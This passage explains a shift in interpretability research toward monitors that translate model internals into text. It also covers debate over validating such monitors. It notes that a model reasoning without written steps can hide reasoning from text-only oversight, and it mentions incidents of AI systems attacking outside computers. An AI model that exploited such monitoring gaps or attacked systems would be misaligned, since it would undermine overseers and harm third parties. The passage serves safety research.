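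Anthropic, which developed attribution graphs, described a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now prioritises work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into text have made more progress and already support monitors that Anthropic uses in production. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

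Lindsey also gives reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of complete accounts. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read only its text may miss more of that reasoning. Investigators also need to explain real incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on outside computers, and often want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time.

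Researchers can test a monitor by checking whether it catches known cases of bad behaviour, which they can't do with a circuit. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a test generalises only if the test rules out other internal explanations that would pass it and fail elsewhere. They give the example of probes, built on sparse autoencoder features, that failed when the data changed. A laboratory that wants to rely on a monitor for new kinds of misbehaviour therefore needs some account of why the monitor works.
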